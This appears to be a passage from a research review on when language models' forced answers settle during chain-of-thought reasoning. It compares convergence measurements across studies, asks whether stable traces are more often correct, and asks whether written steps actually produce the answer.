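### Why repeated readings are not separate votes

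Successive readings of one trace share most of their text, so 27 identical readings are not 27 independent pieces of evidence. In the cosine example, the 27th reading covered 1,728 tokens. The 26th had already covered 96% of them, and both readings used the same query. If the model misread the question early on, all later readings could reflect that mistake.

If a particular wrong answer has a 30% chance of appearing in any one reading, the probability that ten independent readings all give it is about 0.000006. If one shared mistake determined all ten, the probability would still be 0.3. By the earlier correction for correlated traces, 27 readings with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair provide only as much evidence as 27 / (1 + 26 × 0.9) = 1.1 independent readings. Taking readings more often produces more matching answers without adding much evidence. At intervals of 256 tokens, the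 same run of zeros would have contained six readings instead of 27.

Mo and colleagues base their argument on this overlap and acknowledge that they ran no experiment that varied the dependence directly. Under their conclusion, a convergence point is still a valid description of when the forced answer stopped changing, but it is a mistake to use the length of the run as a measure of confidence.

### Five checks, in order

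1. Read every prefix with a second wording, and compute the scores separately for each. This adds only one short answer per prefix. Distrust the score if the wordings often disagree after the supposed convergence point, or if that point moves substantially. If they disagree only early on, the early readings are the suspect part. Agreement doesn't rule out a placeholder, especially if both wordings return 0 or a bare letter.

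2. Apply a second readout to a random sample of prefixes from long runs of agreement. Continuation sampling is the most informative choice, and 16 continuations per prefix are enough to reveal a large discrepancy. If few of them end on the forced answer, the run doesn't show that the outcome was settled. A cheaper option is the text monitor from *Reasoning Theater*, in which another model predicts the answer from the prefix but may reply "N/A". A repeated forced answer alongside "N/A" could be a placeholder, or the model could have settled without writing its answer down. Continuations help to separate these cases.

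3. For multiple choice, shuffle the options. If the prefix already mentions option letters, the researcher must change them to match the new order. Distrust the score if the letter stays the same while its content changes. Shuffling can't correct for options that are recognisable without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested legal questions with only the options visible and moved the correct option through all four positions. The models' accuracy stayed within 0.022 of its value in the original order.

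4. Sample about 20 answers at the same prefix, and repeat this at several points in the trace. Distrust the switch count if answers from neighbouring prefixes differ no more often than repeated answers from one prefix. With greedy readings, check the gap between the two most probable answers instead, because a switch between near-equal answers is weak evidence of a change of mind.

5. Read the answer from the question alone. In a study of forecasting questions, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forced answer without reasoning matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. With a baseline like that, an average consistency of 0.7 would say little about the reasoning. The first answer may be genuine knowledge, so a match doesn't prove that the readout is faulty. But if consistency is no higher than the baseline, don't use it as evidence that the written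 steps brought the model to its answer.

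## When answers settle in practice

On MATH-500, published estimates of when the answer settles range from about a fifth to about four fifths of the way through a trace. In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) found the early figure for Qwen3-4B. Liu and Wang found the late one for an older DeepSeek model with eight times as many parameters. The difference in models explains only part of the gap, because the two studies also summarised their traces differently, read the answers at different intervals and covered different sets of traces.

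The table lists the main measurements from five studies, all of which forced answers from open-weight models.

| Study | Models | Readings | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Every sentence | Most common convergence point, as a share of steps | Near 0 on NaturalQuestions; about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500; near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024 |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Every sentence | Share of traces whose answer never changes | 58.6% for multiple choice; 19.4% for numeric problems; 53.5% for search queries; 97.7% for tool selection |
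| Datta and colleagues, harder benchmarks | Range not tied to one model | Every sentence | Share of tokens after the last switch | 32–67% |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b | Every sentence | Position of the largest rise in confidence, as a share of tokens | 13–23% for Gemma 4; 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron 8B | At most 40 per trace | Median point from which the answer stays correct, on MATH-500 | 0.20–0.21, 0.19 and 0.32 |
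| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Three versions of Olmo 3 7B | Every heading, bullet point or sentence | Share of addition traces whose answer is correct and stays correct | 0–18.8% at halfway; 0–44.4% at 80% |

### Facts, options and calculations

In Liu and Wang's results, the answer settles later on tasks that need more reasoning. On NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions such as who voiced a film character, the most common convergence ratio was near 0. A model usually either recalls such a fact or doesn't, so further reasoning seldom changes its answer. On a competition problem, there may be no answer to extract until the model has done most of the calculation.

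Liu and Wang report in their abstract that models typically converge after 60% of the steps on mathematics tasks. This is compatible with a peak at 0.8 if the 60% is an average. Suppose ten traces have convergence ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The most common ratio is 0.8, but the mean is 0.6 because a few traces settle very early.

A model can generate a lot of text after its answer has settled, even when the ratio is high. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generated about 240 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 8,500 on AIME 2024. If its steps were about the same length, a ratio of 0.8 on GSM8K would mean that roughly 50 tokens came after the answer settled, while a ratio of 0.9 on AIME would mean 850.

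The GPQA figure probably reflects the format of the questions as well as their difficulty. Liu and Wang seem to have left out the four answer options that most studies give the model. Their prompt doesn't mention options, the answer in their GPQA example is a formula, and one of their models scored 14.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model can favor option C before it starts reasoning, but it is much less likely to guess a formula, so this 0.9 isn't comparable with results from the multiple-choice version.

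Datta and colleagues also found differences between tasks. Qwen3-4B kept the answer it had given without reasoning from start to finish in 58.6% of multiple-choice traces, but in only 19.4% of numeric ones. In tool selection, it almost never changed its answer. The number of possible answers may explain some of this, since a multiple-choice question gives the model only four options to switch between.

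Their headline figure, that Qwen3-4B's answer changes in only 32% of queries, depends on smoothing and on the mix of tasks. In an average of their four tasks weighted by number of traces, the raw answer changes in 37% of queries and the smoothed answer in 31%. Tool selection supplied 1,000 of the 3,500 traces, and without it the raw answer changes in 51% of queries.

When the answer does change, the last switch tends to come fairly late. On multiple-choice questions, an average of 35.7% of Qwen3-4B's reasoning tokens came after it, so the answer settled about 64% of the way through. As noted earlier, this average seems to leave out the traces that never switch. Counting those as settled from the start gives an approximate mean convergence point of

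0.414 × 0.643 = 0.27.

The same calculation for numeric problems gives 46%, compared with 57% for the switching traces alone. The same experiment can therefore give a convergence point of 64% or 27%. Datta and colleagues write that changes typically happen early in the trace. The 64% figure doesn't support this for the last change, although the changes before it may well happen early.

They also tested three harder benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-written questions across many subjects). The traces were longer and contained more switches, but 32–67% of the tokens still came after the last switch. On the original multiple-choice and numeric tasks, that share ranged from 25% to 51% across models. Harder questions seem to have lengthened the traces both before and after the last switch, so the share after it didn't shrink.

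### A single jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues measured how confident the model was in its forced answer. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, confidence was usually close to either its level without reasoning or its level after the full trace, and a single sentence usually produced most of the rise. This fits the pattern mentioned earlier, in which the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest (3,119 traces; 95% interval 4.3 to 4.9).

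The jump may simply mark the sentence that completes the calculation. In the lemon-tree trace, step 7 carries out the division and writes down 12. If the model has to answer before that step, it must do the division itself, but afterwards it only has to copy the result. Its confidence could therefore rise sharply at step 7 even if its internal computation had been moving gradually towards 12.

Every trace has a largest rise, so finding one doesn't show that the answer formed suddenly. The evidence for suddenness is how large that rise is compared with the others. The 4.6 figure applies to one model on one benchmark, and Scalena and colleagues describe noisier patterns for Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B. They also report that after the jump, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels, so the jump's position should be reasonably close to the convergence point.

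The positions in the table come only from traces that passed the filter described earlier. The filter removes questions that the model could already answer without reasoning, many of which would have a convergence point of 0. It also requires confidence in the correct answer to rise, which removes most traces that end on a wrong answer. In most of the remaining traces, the model starts with a wrong answer and ends with the correct one.

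The filter makes the average position later, much as excluding traces without a switch does in Datta and colleagues' results. Suppose half of a model's traces start and stay on the correct answer, while the other half reach it 60% of the way through. The mean convergence point across all traces is 30%, but only the later half would pass the filter, so the filtered mean would be 60%. Gemma 4's jumps came in the first quarter of the trace even after filtering, so the filter can't explain why they looked early.

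Whether a trace appears to go straight to its answer also depends on how a researcher treats low-confidence readings. Of 4,366 gpt-oss-20b traces on MATH-500, only 11% had no intermediate answer that differed from the final one. Counting only answers above the confidence threshold raises the share to 59%. Many of the low-confidence answers could be placeholders like those described in the previous section.

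Scalena and colleagues compared pairs of gpt-oss-20b traces on the same MATH-500 problem and found that they often shared intermediate answers. The median overlap between the two sets of answers was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. This suggests that certain wrong or partial answers are characteristic of a problem. Traces with more intermediate answers were also longer, with a median length of 252 tokens for those with none and 893 for those with four or more.

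### Why MATH-500 gives both 0.2 and 0.8

Brown and colleagues sampled 500 traces per model on MATH-500, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's traces, the forced answer became correct before the end and stayed correct at every later reading. In these traces, the answer settled at a median of 21% of the trace length. A repeat sample gave the same median, and a run with twice the token limit gave 20%.

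This measure needs an answer key, so it doesn't capture convergence in the strict sense, but the difference seems to have little effect on the position. Brown and colleagues compared the two definitions on 40,000 readings from Qwen3-4B, using problems chosen for intermediate difficulty. The definitions disagreed on 689 readings, all from stretches where the model had settled on a wrong answer.

The median covers only the traces that settled early on a correct answer. If the remaining 12% counted as settling last, the full-sample median would be the 57th percentile of the traces that did settle, which is somewhat later than 21%.

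Using a median instead of an average makes a larger difference. Brown and colleagues calculated that if each trace stopped at its first stably correct reading, or ran in full if it had none, Qwen3-4B's average length would fall from 4,151 to 1,704 tokens, or 41% of the original. This is about twice the median position of 21% because the traces that never settled keep their full length. If they all ran to the 8,192-token limit, they would contribute about 1,000 of the 1,704 tokens. If Liu and Wang's 60% is an average, it is more comparable to the 41% than to the median.

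The number of readings can also move the convergence point. Brown and colleagues read at paragraph breaks and before phrases such as "Wait", up to 40 times per trace. Liu and Wang read after every sentence, which gives more chances to catch a late mismatch. Suppose the answer settles a fifth of the way through, but each later reading has an independent 1% chance of returning a different answer. With 32 readings left, 72% of traces would still appear to settle at that point. With 160 left, only 20% would, and the rest would appear to settle later, even though the reasoning was the same.

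Trace length affects the comparison too. Qwen3-4B wrote about twice as much per problem as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which averaged 1,959 tokens on MATH-500. Multiplying the typical position by the average length gives a crude estimate of how many tokens each model needed:

- Qwen3-4B: 0.21 × 4,151, or about 870 tokens.
- Nemotron 8B, an NVIDIA model: 0.32 × 2,937, or about 940 tokens.
- R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: 0.6 × 1,959, or about 1,200 tokens.

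The token counts are much closer together than the ratios. Nemotron's later ratio may mostly reflect how much less it writes after reaching the answer. These estimates mix medians with averages, so they can't show which model settles first.

### Late settling in addition

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* gives a contrary case, using three successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The first learned from example responses, the second also from preferences between responses, and the third also from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Each version wrote traces for the same 77 problems adding four- or six-digit numbers, then gave forced answers from prefixes of all three versions' traces.

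Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of traces had reached a correct answer and kept it, whichever model version wrote the trace and whichever version answered. At 80% of the way through, the share ranged from 0% to 44.4% across pairings of the two versions. At the end, it ranged from 40.0% to 84.4%. The end point excludes the last piece of reasoning, which often states the answer.

But the models could often give the correct sum from the question alone. In traces that ended correctly, accuracy then dipped and recovered only near the end, as it did in the paper's other addition test, described in the previous section.

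When a model's answer starts out correct, becomes wrong and then recovers, the convergence point marks only the recovery. Suppose a ten-step trace gives the correct sum at reading 0, wrong answers at readings 1 to 8, and the correct sum again at readings 9 and 10. Its convergence point is step 9, although the model could have answered correctly before writing anything. A late convergence point therefore doesn't show that the model needed the earlier steps to find the answer.

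Both studies require the answer to stay correct, so the definition can't explain why these results differ so much from those of Brown and colleagues. On MATH-500, about 44% of all Qwen3-4B traces met this requirement by 21% of the way through, while no pairing in the other study reached 19% by the halfway point. The task is one likely reason, because written addition produces digits and partial sums that resemble answers. The models also differ. Olmo's Instruct version learned to keep its responses short, so its traces may contain less rechecking after the answer, which would place convergence proportionally later in the trace.

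### Model family, size and training

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the jump depends more on the model family than on task difficulty. They tested both Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and their ranges for the jump's position don't overlap. By contrast, *Reasoning Theater* had linked early answers mainly to easy questions. The filter depends on what each model can answer without reasoning, so the two models' remaining traces cover different questions, which weakens the comparison between families.

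Datta and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and four Qwen3 models, so their results allow a partial check. If traces without a switch are counted as settled from the start, the mean convergence point on numeric problems is 34–46% for the Qwen3 models and 55–69% for gpt-oss-20b. On multiple choice, it is 19–32% for the Qwen3 models and 23–32% for gpt-oss-20b. In these results, gpt-oss-20b therefore settles later on numeric problems but not on multiple choice.

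Some of the numeric gap could come from the readout, because Datta and colleagues read only the first token of a number, which can hide a change between answers that start with the same token. On AIME 2025, Scalena and colleagues found these first-token collisions in 12.1% of Qwen3-14B's traces but only 0.8% of gpt-oss-20b's, which suggests that a first-token reading would hide more changes in Qwen3.

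The convergence point can also change with the reasoning effort setting, even when the model's weights stay the same. On numeric problems, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 307 tokens after the last switch at medium effort and 824 at high effort. By the calculation above, its mean convergence point was 69% at medium effort and 55% at high effort. A comparison between model families should therefore state the effort setting.

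The evidence on whether larger models settle earlier is mixed. Liu and Wang tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally settled earlier. Datta and colleagues saw no consistent trend across their models. By the same calculation, the mean convergence point on numeric problems falls from 46% to 43%, 40% and 34% as the Qwen3 models grow from 4 to 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. On multiple-choice problems, it goes from 27% to 32%, 29% and 19%. The largest of these models uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its total size may overstate the computation behind each step.

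Less is known about how training affects when answers settle. Models from different families differ in data, architecture and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Of the five studies, only the one on addition follows a single model through successive training stages. Accuracy dipped in the middle of the traces from all three versions, which suggests that the later stages didn't create the dip. But each stage also used different data, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a training method.

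The models in these studies have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and none is a closed frontier model. Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test used a larger model, but its four-sentence chains are a poor guide to models that reason for thousands of tokens. Extrapolating from the smaller open models would be risky even if the size trend were clear. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b are similar in size, with 26 and about 20 billion parameters, but their jumps occur at positions at least 20 percentage points apart.

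## Whether a stable trace is more likely to be correct

On average, correct traces agree with their own final answers more often than wrong traces do. But a trace can also settle early on a wrong answer. The main published comparisons also mix easy and hard questions, which can make stability look more predictive of correctness than it is.

### Correct traces are more consistent on average

Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B solve 50 AQuA problems with each of four methods: ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, least-to-most prompting (which splits a problem into smaller ones), and two kinds of tree search. Accuracy ranged from 75.8% to 84.4%. Consistency was generally low but clearly higher in correct traces than in wrong ones.

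Their result for StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions is less simple. Consistency rose over the course of correct traces and fell over the course of wrong ones, and the two crossed about 60% of the way through. Wrong traces were more consistent before that point, so a score computed from only the first half of each trace would have favoured wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues sampled several traces per question from MATH and MMLU and plotted the distance ratio described earlier, which is below 1 when a trace's own answer is the nearest. Correct traces approached their answer in the early to middle states and stayed close to it. Wrong traces fluctuated more and stayed far from their answer for longer. Each plot covers traces with the same number of states, so trace length can't explain the difference.

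The size and reliability of the difference are harder to judge, because the section with the curves gives neither the model nor the number of traces. If the curves are averages, a few extreme traces could also dominate them. For example, nine traces with a ratio of 0.8 and one with a ratio of 4 have a mean of 1.12, which is above 1 even though nine of the ten are closest to their own answer.

### Wrong answers can settle early too

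Zhou and colleagues also report that, within each method, wrong traces converge faster than correct ones. With Monte Carlo tree search, wrong traces gathered around a wrong answer 20–40% of the way through, while correct traces reached the right answer only in the last fifth.

To test this, they take the list of normalised distances to the options at each step and measure how far it is from the list at the end of the trace. If dᵢ is that gap at step i, they fit

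log dᵢ ≈ α + βi

and use e^β as a convergence coefficient. It is the factor by which the gap shrinks per step, so gaps of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give a coefficient of 0.5. A smaller coefficient means faster convergence. Wrong traces had smaller coefficients than correct ones, with a p-value of 0.008.

Another passage in the same appendix defines dᵢ as the distance to the correct answer. This result probably doesn't use that definition, because a wrong trace usually stays far from the correct answer and would have a coefficient near or above 1.

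Bachmann and colleagues measured a trace's stability as the share of continuations that end on the trace's own answer. They found that correct answers don't always have higher stability, and that stability was sometimes high very early in traces that ended on a wrong answer. They give only example curves, which show that this happens but not how often.

On AIME 2024 problems that a model sometimes failed, they found sharp drops in the chance of a correct ending in 18% of correct traces from Qwen3-32B and 41% from Qwen3-0.6B. For a correct trace, this chance is the same as its stability. In other correct traces, stability stayed near zero until the very end, which they attribute almost entirely to guessing. This happened in 20% of correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and none from Qwen3-32B. A correct trace can therefore have low stability because the model recovered from a wrong turn or guessed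 correctly.

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, measured how often wrong answers settle early when a model reasons about an image. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly and scored the options after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. On average across five sets of questions, the wrong option scored highest at the midpoint and at both later points in 33.8% of these errors.

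With only five readings, the method could miss brief changes and make settling look more common than it was. The wrong option's lead could also be small. After the first quarter of the reasoning, its average probability was 0.285, compared with 0.266 for the correct option.

The 33.8% figure covers only errors, so it doesn't show that answers that settle early are more likely to be wrong. If more than 33.8% of correct traces settled by the midpoint, an answer that settled early would be more likely to be correct than one that settled late. The study does show that a model can settle without using all the evidence it has. Pan and colleagues replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one after the full reasoning. This lowered the probability of the correct option by 0.074 on average, but that of the chosen wrong option by only 0.015. The original image was therefore still raising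 the probability of the correct option relative to the wrong one, but the written reasoning outweighed this effect.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared an agent's repeated runs of the same task. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, searched for documents and answered 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Many of these questions require facts from more than one document. Mehta and Datta measured how similar the model's activations were across runs at the fourth step, rather than reading intermediate answers.

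On 62 questions that the agent answered with at least 80% accuracy, the average similarity was 0.903. On 21 questions that it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, it was 0.932. The difference wasn't statistically significant. These results give no sign that runs converge more when they are correct, but the wrong group has too few questions to prove that the two are equal.

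Variation in the number of steps between runs, a cruder measure of stability, did differ between the groups. It was about twice as large in the consistently wrong group, with a standard deviation of 23.5% of the mean, compared with 11.2% in the other group. Whether an agent's stability tracks correctness may therefore depend on which aspect of its behaviour researchers measure.

Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent more stable by instructing it at the third step to commit to one strategy. Compared with neutral text of the same length, the instruction reduced variation in the number of steps by 28%. Accuracy again did not differ significantly, at 90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the neutral text.

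### Why the two main comparisons seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues find that correct traces converge sooner than incorrect ones, while Zhou and colleagues find the opposite. The two studies differ in at least five ways.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of convergence | The distances to all options approach their final values | The trace's own answer becomes the nearest |
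| Candidates | The options in the question | The final answers of the sampled traces |
| Questions on which all traces agree | Included | Excluded |
| Grouping of traces | By fifths of each trace | By number of states |
| Data | Llama-3.1-70B, 50 problems per method | Model and sample size not given with the curves |

The first row gives the best-supported explanation. When Zhou and colleagues check which answer is nearest, as Zhang and colleagues do, they also find that correct traces match their final answer more often. The results differ only when one study measures the combined movement of all the distances.

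That movement can be largely unrelated to the leading answer. Suppose a question has three single-token options, A, B and C, so the distance to each is 1/p before normalising. The table compares an earlier state with the final state in two invented traces.

| | Earlier probabilities of A, B, C | Final probabilities of A, B, C | Gap between the two lists of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 | 0.39, 0.60, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.01 |
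| Trace 2 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.56 |

Trace 1 changes its answer from B to A, but the gap is tiny because the unlikely option C dominates both lists. Trace 2 favours A throughout, but the gap is large because B becomes much less likely. The convergence coefficient therefore places trace 1 almost at its end point and trace 2 far from its own, while the consistency score would rank them the other way round.

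Wrong traces can therefore converge faster and be less consistent at the same time. The wrong AQuA traces may have resembled trace 1, but this is conjecture. The paper's main finding is that wrong traces are less consistent, but one appendix passage contradicts this by describing failed traces as ones that "remain highly consistent around a wrong option".

The other differences are real, but neither paper tests whether they affect the result:

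- Candidates: Traces on easy questions face fewer rivals in the method of Zhang and colleagues, whereas every AQuA question has five options.
- Excluded questions: If unanimously wrong traces settle early, dropping them makes the remaining wrong traces look slower. But the filter also removes unanimously correct questions, so the net effect could go either way.
- Grouping: The convergence coefficient is a rate per step, so it depends on length. If the gap shrinks to a sixteenth over four steps, the coefficient is 0.5. If it shrinks by the same amount over eight steps, the coefficient is 0.71, even though both traces follow the same path relative to their length. Wrong traces would look faster if they were simply shorter.
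- Sample size: If Zhou and colleagues drew ten traces per problem, as in their verifier tests, an accuracy of 84.4% leaves 78 wrong traces. These probably come from a small number of hard problems, so a few unusual problems could shape the whole pattern.

Computing both measures on the same traces, with and without the unanimous questions, would show which of these matter.

### Success and failure can have the same score

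Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sort traces into eight categories. They sample continuations from points along a trace and check whether the correct answer is the most common result at the start, along the way and at the end. They then compare this with the answer the trace gave. In the invented examples below, the correct answer is 18, and consistency is the share of the four readings that match the trace's answer.

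| Category | Leading answer at four points | Answer given | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable success | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 1 |
| Rescue | 12, 12, 18, 18 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Detour success | 18, 12, 12, 18 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Fragile success | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Never discovered | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Escape | 18, 18, 12, 12 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Failed rescue | 12, 18, 18, 12 | 12 | 0.5 |
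| Stochastic miss | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 12 | 0 |

Each success in the table has a failure with the same consistency. A model scores 1 whether it holds the right answer throughout or the same wrong answer throughout. A rescue and an escape each contain one lasting change of answer, from wrong to right in a rescue and from right to wrong in an escape, so a rule that penalised every change would penalise both.

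The match isn't always this exact. "Never discovered" means only that the correct answer never leads, so it also includes traces that switch between several wrong answers and score much lower on consistency. Consistency would separate right from wrong answers fairly well if most failures were of that kind, but not if most stayed on one wrong answer.

Fragile successes and stochastic misses occur because each trace is a single random draw. If 60% of continuations from the last reading end on 18, some traces will still end on 12. Some of these cases may also be measurement errors, since Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues normally draw only 16 continuations per point. If an answer has a true probability of 55% and a single rival has the rest, the rival will lead in about 26% of samples of 16.

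In a comparison of sixteen models on four benchmarks, models with similar accuracy could have markedly different mixes of categories. A link between stability and correctness in one model may therefore not hold in another that is just as accurate.

Zhou and colleagues report that only 1.8% of their wrong traces came close to the correct answer in the middle of the reasoning. This suggests that few of their failures involved finding the correct answer partway through and then losing it, although a trace can come close to an answer without that answer being the leading candidate.

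### Easy questions are both stable and correct

As explained earlier, pooling easy and hard questions can make a stability score look predictive when it can't separate the traces of any one question. Pooling can even reverse the relationship that holds within each question. Suppose a model answers each of these questions ten times:

| | Correct traces | Their consistency | Wrong traces | Their consistency |
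|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard question | 1 | 0.3 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 10 | 0.75 on average | 10 | 0.45 on average |

Within each question, every wrong trace is more consistent than every correct one, so the AUROC is 0. When the questions are pooled, the correct traces are more consistent by 0.30 and the AUROC is 0.81. A researcher who saw only the pooled figures would pick the most consistent trace for each question, and it would be wrong every time.

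He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, measured how much this matters for a different kind of score. They sampled 32 traces per question from four open-weight models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier on the model's activations about 15% of the way through a trace to predict whether its final answer would be correct. The table shows the average AUROC on new questions, first with traces pooled across questions and then comparing only traces of the same question.

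| Benchmark | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Among traces for the same question, the classifier was barely better than guessing, except for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, where the AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

In a related test on GSM8K, a small neural network predicted well whether the model's final answer would be correct, using activations from so early in the reasoning that forced answers were almost never correct. The network probably relied on signs of how hard the question was for the model, since the prediction couldn't have come from an answer the model had already found.

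These are activation classifiers, so the results don't show how far a consistency score would fall under the same test. The results also depend on how early in the reasoning the classifiers are applied. When He and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of correct and wrong traces from the same question and applied it near the end of the reasoning, its within-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. Information about which trace is better appears mostly late, when the text may already contain the answer or most of the work towards it. Training the classifier also required an answer key.

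Differences between models cause a similar problem. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four benchmarks and examined the quarter of model-benchmark pairs with the highest accuracy relative to the benchmark. In these pairs, the leading answer changed less often than average (by 0.68 standard deviations) and the models committed earlier (by 0.53). This shows that stronger models tend to be more stable, but it doesn't show that a model's stable traces are more accurate than its other traces.

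About 64% of the variance in commitment time was between traces of the same model on the same benchmark, which a comparison of strong and weak models does not address. The temperature test also shows that commitment time and accuracy can change separately. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 delayed commitment on average in four models on GSM8K, but its effect on accuracy varied by model.

### Popular answers have a head start

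Comparing traces of the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but it leaves a bias towards common answers. Suppose a model ends on 18 in 70% of its traces and on 12 in the other 30%. Continuations sampled from the question alone split in the same proportions, so traces that will end on 18 start with a stability of 0.7 and those that will end on 12 start with 0.3, whichever answer is correct.

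Traces that end in the model's most common answer tend to look more stable from the first reading. If the model is usually right, that answer is usually correct, so correct traces look more stable. But on questions where the most common answer is wrong, the traces that reach it look more stable too. A stability score could therefore add little information beyond a majority vote.

A rise in stability later in the trace isn't evidence that the answer is correct either. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among traces that end correctly, the average chance of a correct ending never falls from one token to the next, although it can fall within individual traces, as it did in many of theirs. The proof doesn't depend on the answer being correct, so it also applies to traces that end on a given wrong answer. On average, both kinds of trace become more stable as they approach their end.

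Prefix consistency, a measure of stability, improved on a majority vote over the same traces in many settings. This is some of the best evidence that stability helps predict correctness beyond how common an answer is.

### What a high or a low score supports

How much a score should change one's belief depends on how often correct and wrong traces get that score, and on how often the model is right in the first place. Suppose a researcher calls a consistency of at least 0.8 high, and finds that 60% of correct traces and 40% of wrong traces have a high score. These rates are invented. If the model is right 70% of the time, 1,000 traces contain 700 correct ones, of which 420 score high, and 300 wrong ones, of which 120 score high. The probability that a high-scoring trace is correct is

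420 / (420 + 120) = 78%.

For a low score, it is 280 / (280 + 180) = 61%. The table repeats the calculation for hard questions, which the model gets right 20% of the time. The last row assumes that these questions also lead to a common mistake, which reverses the rates, so wrong traces score high more often than correct ones.

| Questions | Correct overall | Correct if the score is high | Correct if the score is low |
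|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 70% | 78% | 61% |
| Hard | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| Hard, with a common mistake | 20% | 14% | 27% |

A high score is evidence that the model's answer changed little while it reasoned, provided the repeated answer isn't a placeholder. It makes the answer somewhat more likely to be correct only if correct traces score high more often than incorrect ones on that kind of question. Even then, the answer may be more likely wrong than right, as in the second row.

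A low score suggests that the leading answer changed or took a long time to settle. In the first row, 61% of low-scoring traces are correct, so discarding them would throw away more correct answers than wrong ones. The low score could come from a rescue, in which later reasoning fixed an early mistake. A low score is therefore a better reason to sample the question again or check the answer than to reject it.

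To use either score, a researcher needs to know how often correct traces and wrong traces are stable, measured on labelled questions with the same model and readout. To choose between two answers to one question, the researcher needs rates that come from comparing traces within questions. If the two rates are equal, the more stable answer is no more likely to be correct.

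## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A trace whose answer settles early scores as stable, but the model may have reached that answer before it wrote the steps. Someone who reads the trace to learn how the model decided could then mistake a justification for the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Three senses of faithfulness

*Drop the Act* distinguishes temporal, logical and causal faithfulness, and reasoning can be faithful in one sense but not another. For example, a valid proof that ends with a long restatement is logically but not temporally faithful, and a short invalid proof can be the reverse.

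Convergence measures only whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. Suppose the question is how many pens Mia has left after she buys 5 packs of 12 and gives 15 pens away. The table shows an invented trace.

| Step | Text of the step | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (question alone) | 45 |
| 1 | Mia buys 5 packs of 12 pens. | 45 |
| 2 | That makes 50 pens. | 45 |
| 3 | She gives 15 of them away. | 45 |
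| 4 | 50 − 15 = 45, so she has 45 left. | 45 |

Every reading is 45, so the consistency is 1 and the convergence point is 0. The answer is also correct. But step 2 should give 60 pens, not 50, and 50 − 15 is 35, so 45 doesn't follow from the steps. Correcting both lines would make the derivation valid without changing any of the scores.

Forced answering doesn't establish whether the steps caused the answer in either version. It shows that the model can reach 45 without the later steps, but not which computation produced 45 when the model wrote the whole trace. Similarly, a person who can do this sum mentally might still do it on paper and report the written result. One test is to change the 60 in the corrected version to 70 and see whether the answer changes to 55.

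*Drop the Act* places the commitment point at the first prefix whose forced answer is correct and labels every later step performative. According to the paper, this definition preserves self-correction, because a model that first answers 1,200 and then corrects itself to 200 commits only at the correction. That works only if the model never loses the correct answer again. In the lemon-tree trace, where the correct answer is 12, the forced answer is first correct at step 4, so the definition would label the division at step 7, the doubt at step 8 and the resolution at step 9 as performative. The paper lists as a limitation that forced answering does not show entailment or causation.

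### The early-answering test

Lanham and colleagues ran their 2023 early-answering test on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 chains per question. They plotted how often the answer from a partial chain matched the answer from the full one, and summarized the results as the area over this curve, which is roughly one minus the average match rate.

The score was 0.44 on AQuA but only 0.02 to 0.07 on three sets of school science questions. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the science sets. The score had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, had the second-highest score, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

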